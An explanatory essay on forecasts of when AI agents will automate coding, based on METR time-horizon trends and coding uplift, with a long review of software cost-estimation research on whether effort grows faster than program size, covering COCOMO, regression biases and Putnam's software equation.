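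The project has since reduced its reliance on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed disagreement over superexponential growth among the method's "huge weaknesses". They now give most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these guesses, the excess would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

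After combining this method with the others and making their own adjustments, the three authors gave these forecasts for an automated coder, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
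| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August methods based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave him similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. But they aren't fully independent checks, because he guessed the inputs to all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards values that confirmed what they already believed.

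In November, the project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

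The main reason was a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it has historically, with AI itself causing perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This would shorten the horizon's doubling time even if d were exactly 1, because effective compute would grow faster. Shorter doubling times in 2027 would therefore be poor evidence that long projects are easier than they look, unless forecasters first subtract the effect of faster research.

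Karthik Tadepalli, who had written an explainer largely confirming METR's findings, thinks forecasters have reacted too strongly to them. He argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that the findings concern only how far AI is automating AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often think the delay will come later, when AI companies need data from other fields, so METR's estimate gives them no reason to change their minds.

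## What a size exponent would do to the growth of time horizons

The AI Futures Project chose d mostly by judgement, so data on how difficulty changes as projects grow would help. Software researchers have decades of data on the size exponent b, but b describes human effort. To use it for agents, a forecaster has to convert it into a growth rate for the time horizon. Somewhat surprisingly, the horizon grows faster if large projects are disproportionately hard for people but not for agents.

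The calculations below are illustrations worked out here from simple assumptions, and don't come from a published forecast.

### Converting a size exponent into a doubling time

Suppose human effort grows as size^b and a project's difficulty for an agent grows as size^c. Suppose also that the difficulty agents can handle at a 50% success rate doubles every D months.

One way to give "difficulty" a meaning is to count the steps an agent has to get right. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a model in which a task has n independent steps and the agent gets each one wrong with probability ε. Its chance of finishing is (1 − ε)^n, which falls to one half at about 0.69/ε steps, so halving ε doubles the number of steps it can manage. D is then the time it takes the error rate to halve, and c describes how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the project. Error rates tend to fall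 as a power of computing power, so if computing power grows exponentially, D stays constant. (Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, which this model leaves out.)

Take D = 4, c = 1 and b = 1.1. After four months, agents can build a program twice as large as before. That program takes people 2.14 times the effort, so the horizon has more than doubled. It doubled after about 3.6 months. In general:

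doubling time of the horizon = D × c/b

doubling time of the program size agents can handle = D × c

| Human exponent b | Agent exponent c | Horizon doubles every | Program size doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 4.4 months | 4.0 months |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 3.6 months | 4.0 months |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 3.3 months | 4.0 months |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 4.0 months | 4.4 months |
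| 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.7 months | 5.2 months |

In the first four rows, agents improve at the same rate and build the same programs, and only the human times differ. When b is above 1, people work more slowly on big programs, so doubling the program size an agent can handle more than doubles its time horizon on METR's scale. When b is below 1, the time horizon less than doubles, so the same progress looks slower.

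If the diseconomy is the same for agents as for people, c equals b and the two cancel. It makes the horizon grow more slowly than agents' underlying ability only if it is worse for agents, as in the last row.

All this applies only to tasks that are long because they involve a lot of software. METR's eight-hour task of writing custom code for graphics chips is long mainly because the code has to be fast, so b has little effect on how long it takes.

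### What the measured trend reveals about the exponents

Measured horizons give the doubling time D × c/b, but not D, c or b separately. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days over 2019–2025 and 131 days since 2023 for Time Horizon 1.1, the version of METR's task suite before the November 2026 update. The later estimate is about 4.3 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, or 3.5 to 5.3 months. Changing b from 0.9 to 1.2 in the table makes a smaller difference than the width of this interval.

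A more recent estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months. This matches the row with b = 1.1 and c = 1, but it also matches b = c with D = 3.6, or b = 1.2 and c = 1 with D = 4.3, so it is not evidence that b is 1.1.

Nguyen and Fithian estimate difficulty directly, from which AI systems fail which tasks, but the units of their scale are arbitrary. Their scale is roughly the logarithm of "difficulty" as used here, so a doubling of difficulty is a fixed step on it. Making that step twice as large changes D and c together but leaves D × c/b unchanged.

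Their estimates are more useful for checking whether c/b stays constant as tasks get longer. If it does, difficulty on their scale should rise linearly with the logarithm of human time. The estimated difficulty roughly follows this pattern, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is flat and c/b is close to zero.

The measured trend in time horizons already reflects b and c if they are constant. A forecaster who extrapolates that trend and then learns that b is 1.2, not 1 as they had assumed, should therefore keep the same horizon forecast and change only their estimate of how much software a given horizon represents. With a 3.6-month doubling time for the horizon and b = 1.2, the size of program agents can build doubles every 4.3 months. The horizon then grows tenfold in 12 months, while program size takes over 14.

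### What would bend the trend

The formula for the doubling time doesn't include the date or the project's size, so as long as D, b and c are constant, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. A large b can make the exponential steeper, but it can't make growth superexponential or subexponential. That happens only if D changes over time or c/b changes with project size.

Computing power provides a close parallel. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argued that the horizon grows as a fixed power of effective training compute. If so, steady growth in compute gives steady growth in the horizon, and halving compute's growth rate halves the horizon's. They checked this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models trained by the same methods with different amounts of compute. The data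 fitted a power of about 0.45, so ten times the compute lengthened the horizon about 2.8 times. The horizon levelled off somewhat among the largest models, and the authors didn't regard the test as decisive.

They calculated from OpenAI's spending projections that slower growth in compute would delay a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033. Both dates now look much too late. Their model excludes the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which would shorten D.

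A change in D should affect many kinds of benchmark, while a change in c/b should show up mainly in time horizons. Kokotajlo used similar reasoning in *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) when he considered why the horizon had grown faster since 2024. Scores on other benchmarks had also started rising faster, including ones that nobody expects to grow superexponentially. He therefore leaned towards attributing the change to companies' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning rather than to superexponential growth. He expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly, but this had not happened by November 2026.

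One reason the ratio c/b could change is that b might rise with project size. It might be close to 1 for small programs, which need only one programmer, and rise to 1.2 once a project needs a team. If c stayed at 1, the horizon's doubling time would fall from 3.6 months to 3.0. This speed-up appears only if forecasters count the team's total effort, including meetings, because a "one-year task" timed as one person working alone for a year includes no meetings for agents to avoid.

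The ratio could also rise if a project outgrows what an agent can keep track of and the agent spends more and more of its time rereading its own code. If c rose from 1 to 1.2 while b stayed the same, the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to 4.3.

Nguyen and Fithian include a hypothetical chart in which the rise in difficulty beyond one day is unusually flat in some stretches and unusually steep in others. METR's usual method assumes a straight line, so checks based on it wouldn't detect this unevenness.

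### A worked forecast from a week to a year

According to Faisal's (2026) *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which covers the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, the best public agents can now complete tasks that take people about a work week, and their time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as a 40-hour week, so reaching it would take 5.6 doublings. The table shows how long those doublings would take if c/b stayed at its present value, or if it moved immediately to a new value and stayed there.

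| c/b from now on | Horizon doubles every | Months to a one-year horizon | Date, starting in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times its present value | 2.9 months | 16 | spring 2028 |
| Present value | 3.6 months | 20 | mid-2028 |
| 1.2 times its present value | 4.3 months | 24 | end of 2028 |

A 20% change in either direction therefore moves the date by only about four months. The change could come from b, c or both. If c stayed fixed, b would have to rise from 1.1 to about 1.4 to produce the first row, or fall to about 0.9 to produce the last.

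A gradual change in the doubling time gives similar results over this range. Six doublings would extend an agent's time horizon from a week to about 15 months of human work. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, all six take 22 months at a constant pace, about 18 months if each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, and about 26 months if each takes 8% longer.

In the faster case, the sixth doubling takes 2.4 months, so c/b has fallen by about a third. If human effort accounted for the whole fall, b would have to rise from 1.1 to about 1.7 for the largest projects, which is higher than any exponent researchers have fitted. Human diseconomies are therefore unlikely to produce this sustained speed-up by themselves. For that to happen, long projects would also have to become relatively easier for agents.

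Other choices matter at least as much as the exponents. Across the confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023, the step from a week to a year takes 20 to 30 months, even with c/b held constant. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about eight months at the current rate, if 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) extrapolates from horizons measured up to April 2026, which had doubled about every 129 days since 2023. At 50% success, it projects a one-week horizon around December 2026 and a one-month horizon around September 2027, with an interval of April 2027 to February 2028 for the one-month horizon. The 3.6-month doubling time gives July 2027 for the one-month horizon, which is within that interval. At 80% success, one of the paper's two trends reaches a one-year horizon in January 2030 and the other in August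 2032.

They also tested such extrapolations by fitting a trend to the leading models released before coding agents arrived in early 2025 and comparing it with the eight leading models that came later. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, typically by a factor of 3.6. That error of nearly two doublings is larger than any constant exponent in the table would produce in the same time, which is a good reason not to take the difference between 16 and 24 months too seriously.

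### Where the views differ

The disagreement about long projects comes down to five questions, each of which affects b, c or both.

- How large is b? With D = 4 and c = 1, the lowest and highest exponents that researchers have fitted, 0.6 and 1.5, give doubling times of 6.7 and 2.7 months. Because the measured trend already reflects b's average value, it matters more whether b is different for projects of months than for tasks of hours.

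- How much of b is coordination? The more of it comes from meetings and handovers, and the less from the software itself, the further c could fall below b for an agent working alone.

- Do defects accumulate? An agent on a long project builds on code it wrote weeks earlier. If larger programs have more defects per line, and agents are worse than people at finding them, c will rise with size. Better automatic tests could prevent this, provided somebody can specify what to test.

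- How does an agent's chance of failure depend on a task's length? Ord first proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate, meaning the same risk of failure in each further minute of human task time. He later concluded that the rate falls as a task goes on, which would make long tasks easier than a constant rate implies. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that comparing success on short and long tasks can't settle this. Agents may become less likely to fail as they proceed, or some tasks may simply be easier than others of the same length.

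- Do agent teams pay human overheads? COCOMO II adjusts its estimates for human factors such as analysts' ability, programmers' experience and team cohesion, as *ACEM* (2026), which proposes a cost model for software built by agents, notes. Copies of the same model don't differ in experience and can read one another's notes quickly, but they can still make incompatible changes to the same program. If preventing this takes agents as large a share of their effort as it takes people, splitting a project among them won't lower c below b.

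## Does effort grow faster than size? Five decades of cost-estimation data

In most software cost models, the size exponent b is somewhat above 1, but researchers who fit b to records of finished projects more often get a value below 1. Jørgensen and Kitchenham (2012), in *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models*, cite a survey of twelve studies in which b ranged from 0.66 to 1.49 and was below 1 in eight. They also looked informally at planning advice on the internet and found several signs that practitioners believe in diseconomies of scale, and none that they believe in economies of scale.

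Much of this disagreement comes from how researchers fit the line and which projects get into the data. After a rough adjustment for both, b is probably close to 1 or slightly above it, but values from about 0.9 to 1.2 are hard to rule out.

### What the COCOMO models assume

Boehm fitted the original COCOMO, published in 1981, to 63 projects. He sorted projects into three kinds. *Organic* projects are familiar and loosely constrained, like a simple stock-control program. *Embedded* projects have to meet tight constraints, like the software in an aircraft. *Semi-detached* projects are in between. A table from the University of Freiburg lists the model's constants for each kind, and the last three columns below are calculated from those constants.

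| Kind of project | a | b | Person-months for 10,000 lines | Person-months for 100,000 lines | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 3.2 | 1.05 | 36 | 403 | × 11.2 |
| Semi-detached | 3.0 | 1.12 | 40 | 521 | × 13.2 |
| Embedded | 2.8 | 1.20 | 44 | 703 | × 15.8 |

The estimator then rates the project on 15 other attributes, such as required reliability and programmer skill, and multiplies the starting figure by a number for each rating. For a 10,000-line program that handles electronic funds transfers, the ratings might raise the estimate by 35%, from 44 person-months to about 60.

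The Freiburg table sorts projects partly by size, with organic projects under 50,000 lines and semi-detached ones under 300,000. An estimator who follows that rule switches to a higher exponent as projects grow. Moving from a 10,000-line organic program to a million-line embedded one then multiplies the estimate by 310, as if b were 1.25, which is higher than any exponent in the table. The value of b therefore depends on what else changes as projects get bigger.

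COCOMO II, which the USC Center for Software Engineering calibrated to 161 projects, replaced the three kinds with a sliding exponent:

b = 0.91 + 0.01 × (sum of five scale factors)

*Impacts of Bad ESP (Early Size Predictions) on Software Effort Estimation* (Mathew, Menzies and Hihn, 2016) describes what the estimator rates for each factor, and the *COCOMO Quick Reference* lists the values.

| Scale factor | What the estimator rates | Very low | Nominal | Very high |
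|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedentedness | Whether the team has built this kind of software before | 6.20 | 3.72 | 1.24 |
| Flexibility | Whether the process is rigidly defined or only the general goals are | 5.07 | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Architecture and risk | How many interfaces the team has defined and how many risks it has eliminated | 7.07 | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| Team cohesion | How easily the people involved work together | 5.48 | 3.29 | 1.10 |
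| Process maturity | How well established the organisation's working methods are | 7.80 | 4.68 | 1.56 |
| Sum | | 31.62 | 18.97 | 6.32 |

With nominal ratings throughout, b is 1.0997, a figure that Softstar Systems, which makes estimating software, also gives. The worst ratings in the table raise b to 1.23 and the best lower it to 0.97, so COCOMO II does allow a slight economy of scale. For a program of 100,000 lines, with every other attribute average, the estimate is

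2.94 × 100^1.0997 = 465 person-months

The manual's figure of 587 person-months for the same program comes from its large-project exponent of 1.15. Here is how much the scale factors matter at different sizes:

| Scale factor ratings | b | 10,000 lines | 100,000 lines | 1,000,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All very high | 0.97 | 28 | 260 | 2,443 |
| All nominal | 1.10 | 37 | 465 | 5,854 |
| All very low | 1.23 | 50 | 833 | 14,027 |

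A badly organised team pays less than twice as much as a well-organised one for a small program, and nearly six times as much for a very large one. (One of the factors goes against the sceptics' argument that vague goals make long projects hard. In COCOMO II, a project with only general goals has a *lower* exponent than one with rigid rules, presumably because the team is free to drop whatever turns out to be expensive.)

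COCOMO II is weaker evidence about b than its four decimal places suggest, because the modelers decided in advance that these five scale factors would change the exponent and that the other ratings would only multiply the total. The exponent is 0.91 only for a project whose five scale factors are all zero, so that figure isn't an estimate of an economy of scale.

COCOMO's accuracy doesn't settle whether effort grows faster than size, because the model can predict well even with a somewhat wrong b. Mathew and his co-authors compared COCOMO with newer estimation methods and were surprised to find that its estimates were as good or better. But they also found that errors of up to 100% in the early size estimate added little to the error in predicted effort, because the model's other ratings matter so much.

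### What independent studies found

Fitted values of the exponent b varied from the start. An IBM study in 1977 put it at 0.91, and in 1981 Boehm put it at up to 1.20. In 1992, Kitchenham examined 12 datasets and concluded that effort was roughly proportional to size, since most of the exponents were not significantly different from 1.

In *Scale Economies in New Software Development*, Banker and Kemerer (1989) tried to reconcile the two sides by letting the answer depend on project size. They used data envelopment analysis, which compares each project with the most productive ones in the data instead of fitting a line through the average. In their account, productivity rises with size up to a *most productive scale size* and falls beyond it. That size varied widely between environments.

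Suppose, for example, that every project needs 400 hours to set up, plus 8 hours per function point, plus an overhead of 0.01 hours times the square of the number of function points. Effort per function point is 13 hours at 100 function points, falls to a minimum of 12 at 200, and rises to 18.4 at 1,000. Around 100 function points, effort grows as if b were 0.77, and around 1,000 as if b were 1.52. A researcher with mostly small projects would report an economy of scale, one with mostly large projects would report a diseconomy, and one with a mixture might well find b close to 1.

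Other researchers found mixed evidence for this pattern. In 1997, Qing Hu compared four formulas on nine datasets and favoured one with a squared term, like the overhead in the example above. Briand, El Emam and Wieczorek doubted his conclusion in *Explaining the Cost of European Space and Military Projects* (1998), because he had not checked for outliers, although one dataset was known to contain an extreme one, and had pooled eight datasets that didn't count lines or hours in the same way.

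Briand and his co-authors ran their own test on 64 space and military projects from the European Space Agency's database, all written in high-level languages. They found b = 0.73 with a standard error of 0.08, which implies that a program ten times as large takes only 5.4 times the effort. They found no sign of a squared term or a most productive size, though they suspected that such a size might show up only in data from a single organisation.

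An exponent of 0.73 is significantly below 1, but size explained only 42% of the variation in effort. A model in which each extra thousand lines adds 323 hours did about as well. Briand's team tested whether the predictions of one model improved the other, and the results didn't favor either. The curved model did better only after they added team size and a measure of real-time constraints, by which point missing data had reduced the sample to 40 projects.

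The Finnish data are probably the best single set. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time* (Premraj, Kitchenham and colleagues, 2005) analysed 602 projects from 1978 to 2003, with sizes from 6 to 5,060 function points. Experts had checked the submissions, and older projects had been re-counted so that the sizes were comparable. The paper found b = 0.96, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.91 to 1.01. Removing 31 outliers raised b to 0.99, and neither estimate could be distinguished from 1.

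Two groups have used the ISBSG database, a large international collection of projects that companies submit voluntarily. *Economies and Diseconomies of Scale in Software Development* (Comstock, Jiang and Davies, 2011) included both project size and team size in its model. It found a strong economy of scale for project size and a similar diseconomy for team size, and offered this as a possible reason for the lack of consensus.

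Lavazza, Morasca and Tosi (2018), in *An Empirical Study on the Factors Affecting Software Development Productivity*, objected that larger programs get larger teams. Holding team size fixed therefore leaves out part of the extra labour a larger program takes. In the space agency data, controlling for team size lowers b from 0.73 to 0.39. An estimate of the total labour a larger program takes should not control for team size.

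Lavazza's own group selected 989 new developments and 1,570 enhancements of existing software from the database. They couldn't fit a statistically significant model to either set as a whole. They then divided the projects by programming language, business area, architecture and use of development tools, and reported the groups in which size explained at least half the variation in effort. That left 20 groups, with these results:

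| Result | Groups | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| b significantly below 1 | 5 | New Java projects (0.77), new Visual Basic projects (0.88) |
| Not distinguishable from 1 | 14 | New C projects (1.03), new telecommunications projects (0.92) |
| b significantly above 1 | 1 | Enhancements in PL/I (1.19) |

The 20 tests aren't independent, because a Java project for a telecommunications company can appear in two of the groups. The researchers also removed many outliers. The lowest exponent, 0.54 for enhancements to financial software, comes from a group of 44 projects from which they had dropped 13.

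### Why the direction of the regression matters

Kitchenham asked in the title of a 2002 paper why researchers couldn't agree on whether software projects have economies of scale. Ten years later, she and Magne Jørgensen explained much of the disagreement by showing that the same data can support either conclusion.

The usual method is to fit a line that predicts log effort from log size and check whether its slope is above or below 1 (see, for example, Banker, Chang and Kemerer, 1994, *Evidence on economies of scale in software development*). The fit minimizes the squared errors in log effort and treats the sizes as exact. One can also fit a line that predicts log size from log effort. If every project lay exactly on one line, the two fits would agree. A slope of 0.8 in the first fit would correspond to a slope of 1/0.8 = 1.25 in the second, and both would mean that effort is proportional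 to size^b, with b = 0.8.

Real projects are scattered, and then the two fits disagree. Let r be the correlation between log effort and log size, and let s(effort) and s(size) be their standard deviations. The two slopes are

slope of effort on size = r × s(effort)/s(size)

slope of size on effort = r × s(size)/s(effort)

Multiplying them gives r², not 1. To turn the second slope into an estimate of b, one takes its reciprocal, which works out as

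b from the reverse fit = b from the usual fit / r²

Suppose a researcher regresses log effort on log size and finds a slope of 0.95 with a correlation of 0.85, which suggests a slight economy of scale. Regressing log size on log effort and inverting the slope gives 0.95/0.85² = 1.31 from the same data, a severe diseconomy. A program ten times as large takes about 9 times the effort by the first estimate and more than 20 times by the second.

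Since r² is below 1 for scattered data, the reverse fit always gives the higher exponent. Jørgensen and Kitchenham ran both fits on ten real datasets. In every dataset, the usual fit indicated either proportional effort or an economy of scale, while the reverse fit indicated either proportional effort or a diseconomy. For one dataset, switching to the reverse fit turned a statistically significant economy into a statistically significant diseconomy. The Shape of Code reports the same inconsistency in Boehm's original COCOMO data.

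The studies above mostly report only the usual fit, but they also report R², the share of variation explained, which for a single predictor is the same as r². That is enough to calculate the reverse exponent (approximately, because some of the studies adjust R² slightly for sample size):

| Projects | b from the usual fit | R² | b from the reverse fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| European space and military | 0.73 | 0.42 | 1.74 |
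| Finnish | 0.96 | 0.68 | 1.41 |
| ISBSG, new Java | 0.77 | 0.68 | 1.13 |
| ISBSG, new Visual Basic | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.23 |
| ISBSG, new C | 1.03 | 0.76 | 1.35 |
| ISBSG, client-server enhancements | 0.82 | 0.58 | 1.42 |
| ISBSG, PL/I enhancements | 1.19 | 0.66 | 1.81 |

Every economy of scale in the table becomes a diseconomy. The space agency projects go from the lowest exponent to one of the highest because their effort is only weakly related to size.

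Which fit is closer to the truth depends on what causes the scatter. If analysts measured size perfectly and projects differed only in their teams' productivity, the usual fit would be right on average, however wide the scatter. But errors in measured size flatten the fitted line. Some projects with the largest recorded sizes were over-counted, so they took less effort than projects that large really take, and some of the smallest were under-counted, so they took more effort than projects that small really take.

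Jørgensen and Kitchenham showed this with 3,000 simulated projects. They made true effort exactly proportional to true size, so the correct value of b was 1, then added random errors of about 10% to both measurements. The usual fit gave 0.80 and the reverse fit gave 1.25. When they removed the error in size, the usual fit gave 1.

They argued that errors this large are realistic. When pairs of analysts counted function points for the same software, their counts differed by a median of 12%. In another set of counts, made with a newer method, the typical spread was 28%. According to several papers, line counts are even less consistent.

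But their simulated projects varied in size only from 100 to 200 units, which makes a 10% error look worse than it would in most real data (they acknowledge that the range is narrow). The bias depends on how large the errors are compared with the spread of sizes:

usual fit's b = true b × (1 − variance of errors in log size / total variance of log size)

Judging by the mean and median project sizes, the standard deviation of log size in the Finnish data is about 1, so a typical project differs from the median size by a factor of about 2.7. The table shows what the true exponent would be if errors in size were the only reason the fitted value of 0.96 was too low.

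| Typical error in measured size | Implied true b for the Finnish projects |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.97 |
| 28% | 1.02 |
| A factor of 1.5 | 1.15 |
| A factor of 1.8 | 1.41 (the reverse fit) |

Disagreements between function-point counters therefore matter only a little in a dataset this varied. The reverse fit is correct only if function points typically misstate the amount of software by a factor of nearly two.

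That isn't absurd, because function points miss most internal computation, as the chess program showed, and leave out requirements for things like security. Two analysts could agree exactly on a count that seriously understates the amount of software. Still, much of the scatter in these data must come from real differences in productivity. Productivity in the Finnish projects ranged from 0.03 to 0.92 function points per hour, and it would be strange if miscounting explained most of a 27-fold range. The true exponent is therefore probably closer to the usual fit than to the reverse one.

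However, a company may budget a fixed number of hours in advance and cut features until the program fits. Size then depends on effort, so it makes more sense to predict size from effort, as the reverse fit does. None of these databases records how many projects worked that way.

Studies also disagree partly because some cover a wider range of project sizes than others. With the same 28% error but half the spread in log size, a true exponent of 1 would be estimated as 0.76. Jørgensen and Kitchenham found that b tended to be lower in datasets where sizes varied less, though the rank correlation of about 0.5 narrowly missed statistical significance.

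### Missing projects and unmeasured differences

Many databases include only projects above some minimum effort. The space agency's database includes only projects that took more than 12 months of work. Another that Kitchenham studied left out changes that took less than 200 hours of staff time. Among the projects Lavazza's group selected, the shortest new development took 320 hours and the shortest enhancement took 322, which looks like another cut-off at two months of 160 hours each.

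Requiring a minimum effort for inclusion in the database biases b downwards, even if size is measured perfectly. Small programs are included only if they took unusually high effort for their size, which flattens the fitted line. In the simulated data, where the true exponent was 1, removing the quarter of projects with the least effort reduced the fitted exponent from 0.79 to 0.55. Also removing the quarter with the most effort reduced it to 0.32. Removing projects by *size* caused no extra bias.

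Unlike measurement error, this problem doesn't go away when sizes vary widely. If log size and log effort both follow a bell curve, with as much scatter as in the Finnish data, leaving out the 10% of projects with the least effort lowers the estimated exponent from its true value of 1 to 0.89. Leaving out 25% lowers it to 0.78. Nobody knows what fraction of projects each database is missing.

Cancelled projects are also missing from the data. If companies tend to abandon large projects that are going badly, the large projects that remain are the ones that went well, and the estimate of b is too low. Voluntary databases have a milder version of the same problem, because well-organised companies are more likely to send in their records.

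Companies may also put their best people on their biggest projects. In the original COCOMO, analysts rated one step above average reduce effort by 14%, and programmers rated one step above average reduce it by another 14%. Suppose the true exponent is 1.10, and a company staffs its usual projects with average people but puts people one step better in both roles on projects ten times as large. With average staff, the large projects would take 12.6 times the effort of the usual ones, but with the better staff they take 9.3 times. A researcher who doesn't know about the staffing would report b = 0.97.

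This bias matters especially for AI agents because METR's time horizons describe how long tasks take people of roughly similar skill, while the exponent b in these databases partly reflects who gets assigned to which projects. If companies do assign staff this way, the exponent for a fixed group of people would be higher than the published figure.

Unmeasured differences can also raise b. If large systems more often have to be extremely reliable, the extra work this requires will look like an effect of size in a simple fit. Adding more variables doesn't necessarily help. In one dataset of Canadian projects, b was 0.94 with size alone and 0.71 once Jørgensen and Kitchenham added the project's duration. The difference is the part of size's effect that goes through duration. Larger projects last longer (with a slope of 0.62), and longer projects take more effort (with a slope of 0.37), so 0.71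 + 0.62 × 0.37 = 0.94.

They used this example to show how fragile the one-variable exponent is, and said they didn't know which figure to trust. But the higher figure seems right for predicting the total effort of a larger program, for the same reason as with team size. A program ten times as large will normally take longer, and its total effort includes the work added by the longer duration.

### The range of b that the data allow

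Jørgensen and Kitchenham concluded that researchers should stop using fitted exponents to judge economies of scale. That seems too strict for a forecaster who only needs a rough range. The biases are real, but their direction is mostly known, and some have a plausible upper limit.

The Finnish projects give an uncorrected b of 0.96. Correcting for errors in measured size raises it to between 1.02 and 1.15, depending on how inaccurate function points are. The smallest project took only 55 hours, so a minimum-effort cutoff probably didn't distort these data much. The median among Lavazza's 20 groups is 0.92. Correcting for a 28% error in size would raise it to about 0.98, and if a minimum-effort cutoff had excluded a tenth of projects, the true figure would be about 1.1. COCOMO II, which accounts for many other differences between projects, uses 1.10 for an average project.

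A range of 0.9 to 1.2 for the exponent covers all of these, and a best guess might be 1.05. The range is a judgement, not a confidence interval. It implies that if a program took one person-year, a program ten times as large would take between 8 and 16. Exponents near 0.6 or 1.5 may be right for particular companies, but as general values they look like artifacts of the method. The lowest published figures tend to come from data with a lot of scatter or a minimum effort, and the larger datasets give 1.4 or above only if nearly all the scatter is attributed to miscounted size.

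It is much less clear whether b rises as projects grow. That question matters more for the growth of time horizons than b's average value. Banker and Kemerer's results and Hu's suggest that b does rise. Briand's team looked for a bend in the space agency data and found none, and Premraj's group thought the Finnish projects lay very close to a straight line. The data are so scattered that a rise in b from 1.0 for small projects to 1.2 for large ones would be easy to miss.

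The data also cover only part of the range that forecasters care about. Among the new developments that Lavazza's group selected, the median project took 3,226 hours, or about 1.6 working years, and the longest took 134,211 hours, or 67 years. Almost no project in these databases took less than a month. The databases therefore provide some evidence about the step from months to decades of human effort, but very little about the step from hours to weeks, where METR has most of its measurements. The latest dataset was released in 2015, so all of them describe people working without AI agents.

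More projects of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the problems lie in how people measure size and which projects they record. Jørgensen and Kitchenham suggested two other approaches. One is a controlled experiment in which researchers assign programs of different sizes to developers at random, although nobody could afford to do this with really large programs. (AI agents might make such experiments affordable, at least for measuring how difficulty grows for agents.)

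The other approach is to examine how projects divide their hours among activities. Steve McConnell, who writes programming handbooks, argues that coding time stays roughly proportional to size while everything else takes up a growing share of the work. If coding were half the work on one project and a third on a project ten times as large, total effort would grow 15-fold, for an exponent of 1.18. Jørgensen and Kitchenham looked for good studies of whether management takes a larger share of the effort on larger projects and couldn't find any.

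## Coordination cost and the limits on adding people

Large projects may take more effort per line partly because many people have to build them together. Someone working alone doesn't hold meetings or train newcomers, and an agent working alone might avoid that work too. How much effort this would save depends on how quickly teams grow as projects get larger, and on how much work each extra person creates for the others.

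### How schedules and teams grow

In COCOMO II, the duration of an average project grows roughly as effort^0.32, so a project with a thousand times the effort takes only about nine times as long but needs a team about 110 times as large. By this formula, a job of one person-year takes about eight months with an average staff of one and a half, and a job of 1,000 person-years takes about six years with an average staff of about 165.

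Lawrence Putnam, who founded the estimation company QSM, published a similar equation in 1978. QSM's *Impossible Region Revisited* gives it as

duration in months = 2.15 × cube root of effort in person-months

This gives 18 months for the 587-person-month example, compared with 30 months from COCOMO II. Duration grows at nearly the same rate in both models, however.

Both equations describe how companies usually staff their projects. A company in no hurry could use fewer people for longer, and Putnam thought this would save a lot of effort.

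### Putnam's trade-off between time and effort

Putnam connected size, effort and duration in what he called the software equation:

size = C × effort^(1/3) × duration^(4/3)

The constant C represents how productive the organisation is. For a program of a given size, effort is proportional to 1/duration^4. Shortening the schedule by 10% multiplies effort by 1/0.9^4, or 1.52, so the project costs 52% more and needs 69% more people at a time. Planning to take 20% longer cuts effort by about half. Putnam and Thayer recommended this, but warned that a company has to decide on it before the project starts.

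If companies schedule projects by the cube-root rule, the equation gives effort growing as size^1.29, a severe diseconomy of scale. But if the team stays the same size, duration is proportional to effort, and the same equation gives effort growing as size^0.6. The diseconomy would then come entirely from bigger teams on tight schedules, and a programmer working alone would need much less effort per line for a large program than for a small one.

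Taken literally, the equation also implies that software becomes almost free if the schedule is long enough. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, cost in several other models instead levels off or rises slightly once a project's duration passes a certain point.

There is very little evidence for the fourth power. Shape of Code's *Putnam's software equation debunked* (2024) traces how Putnam derived it. Putnam noticed that effort/duration² seemed small for easy systems and large for hard ones, so he named it "difficulty". He then plotted productivity (lines per unit of effort) against difficulty for 13 projects and fitted lines to three groups of them. In the main line, fitted to nine projects, productivity was proportional to difficulty^(−2/3). Substituting the definitions of productivity and difficulty into that line gives the software equation.

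The result is very sensitive to the slope of the line. If productivity falls as difficulty^p, effort varies as 1/duration^(2p/(1−p)). A p of 0.67 gives Putnam's fourth power, but 0.6 gives the third power and 0.5 only the second. Nine projects are too few to determine p precisely enough to distinguish between these powers.

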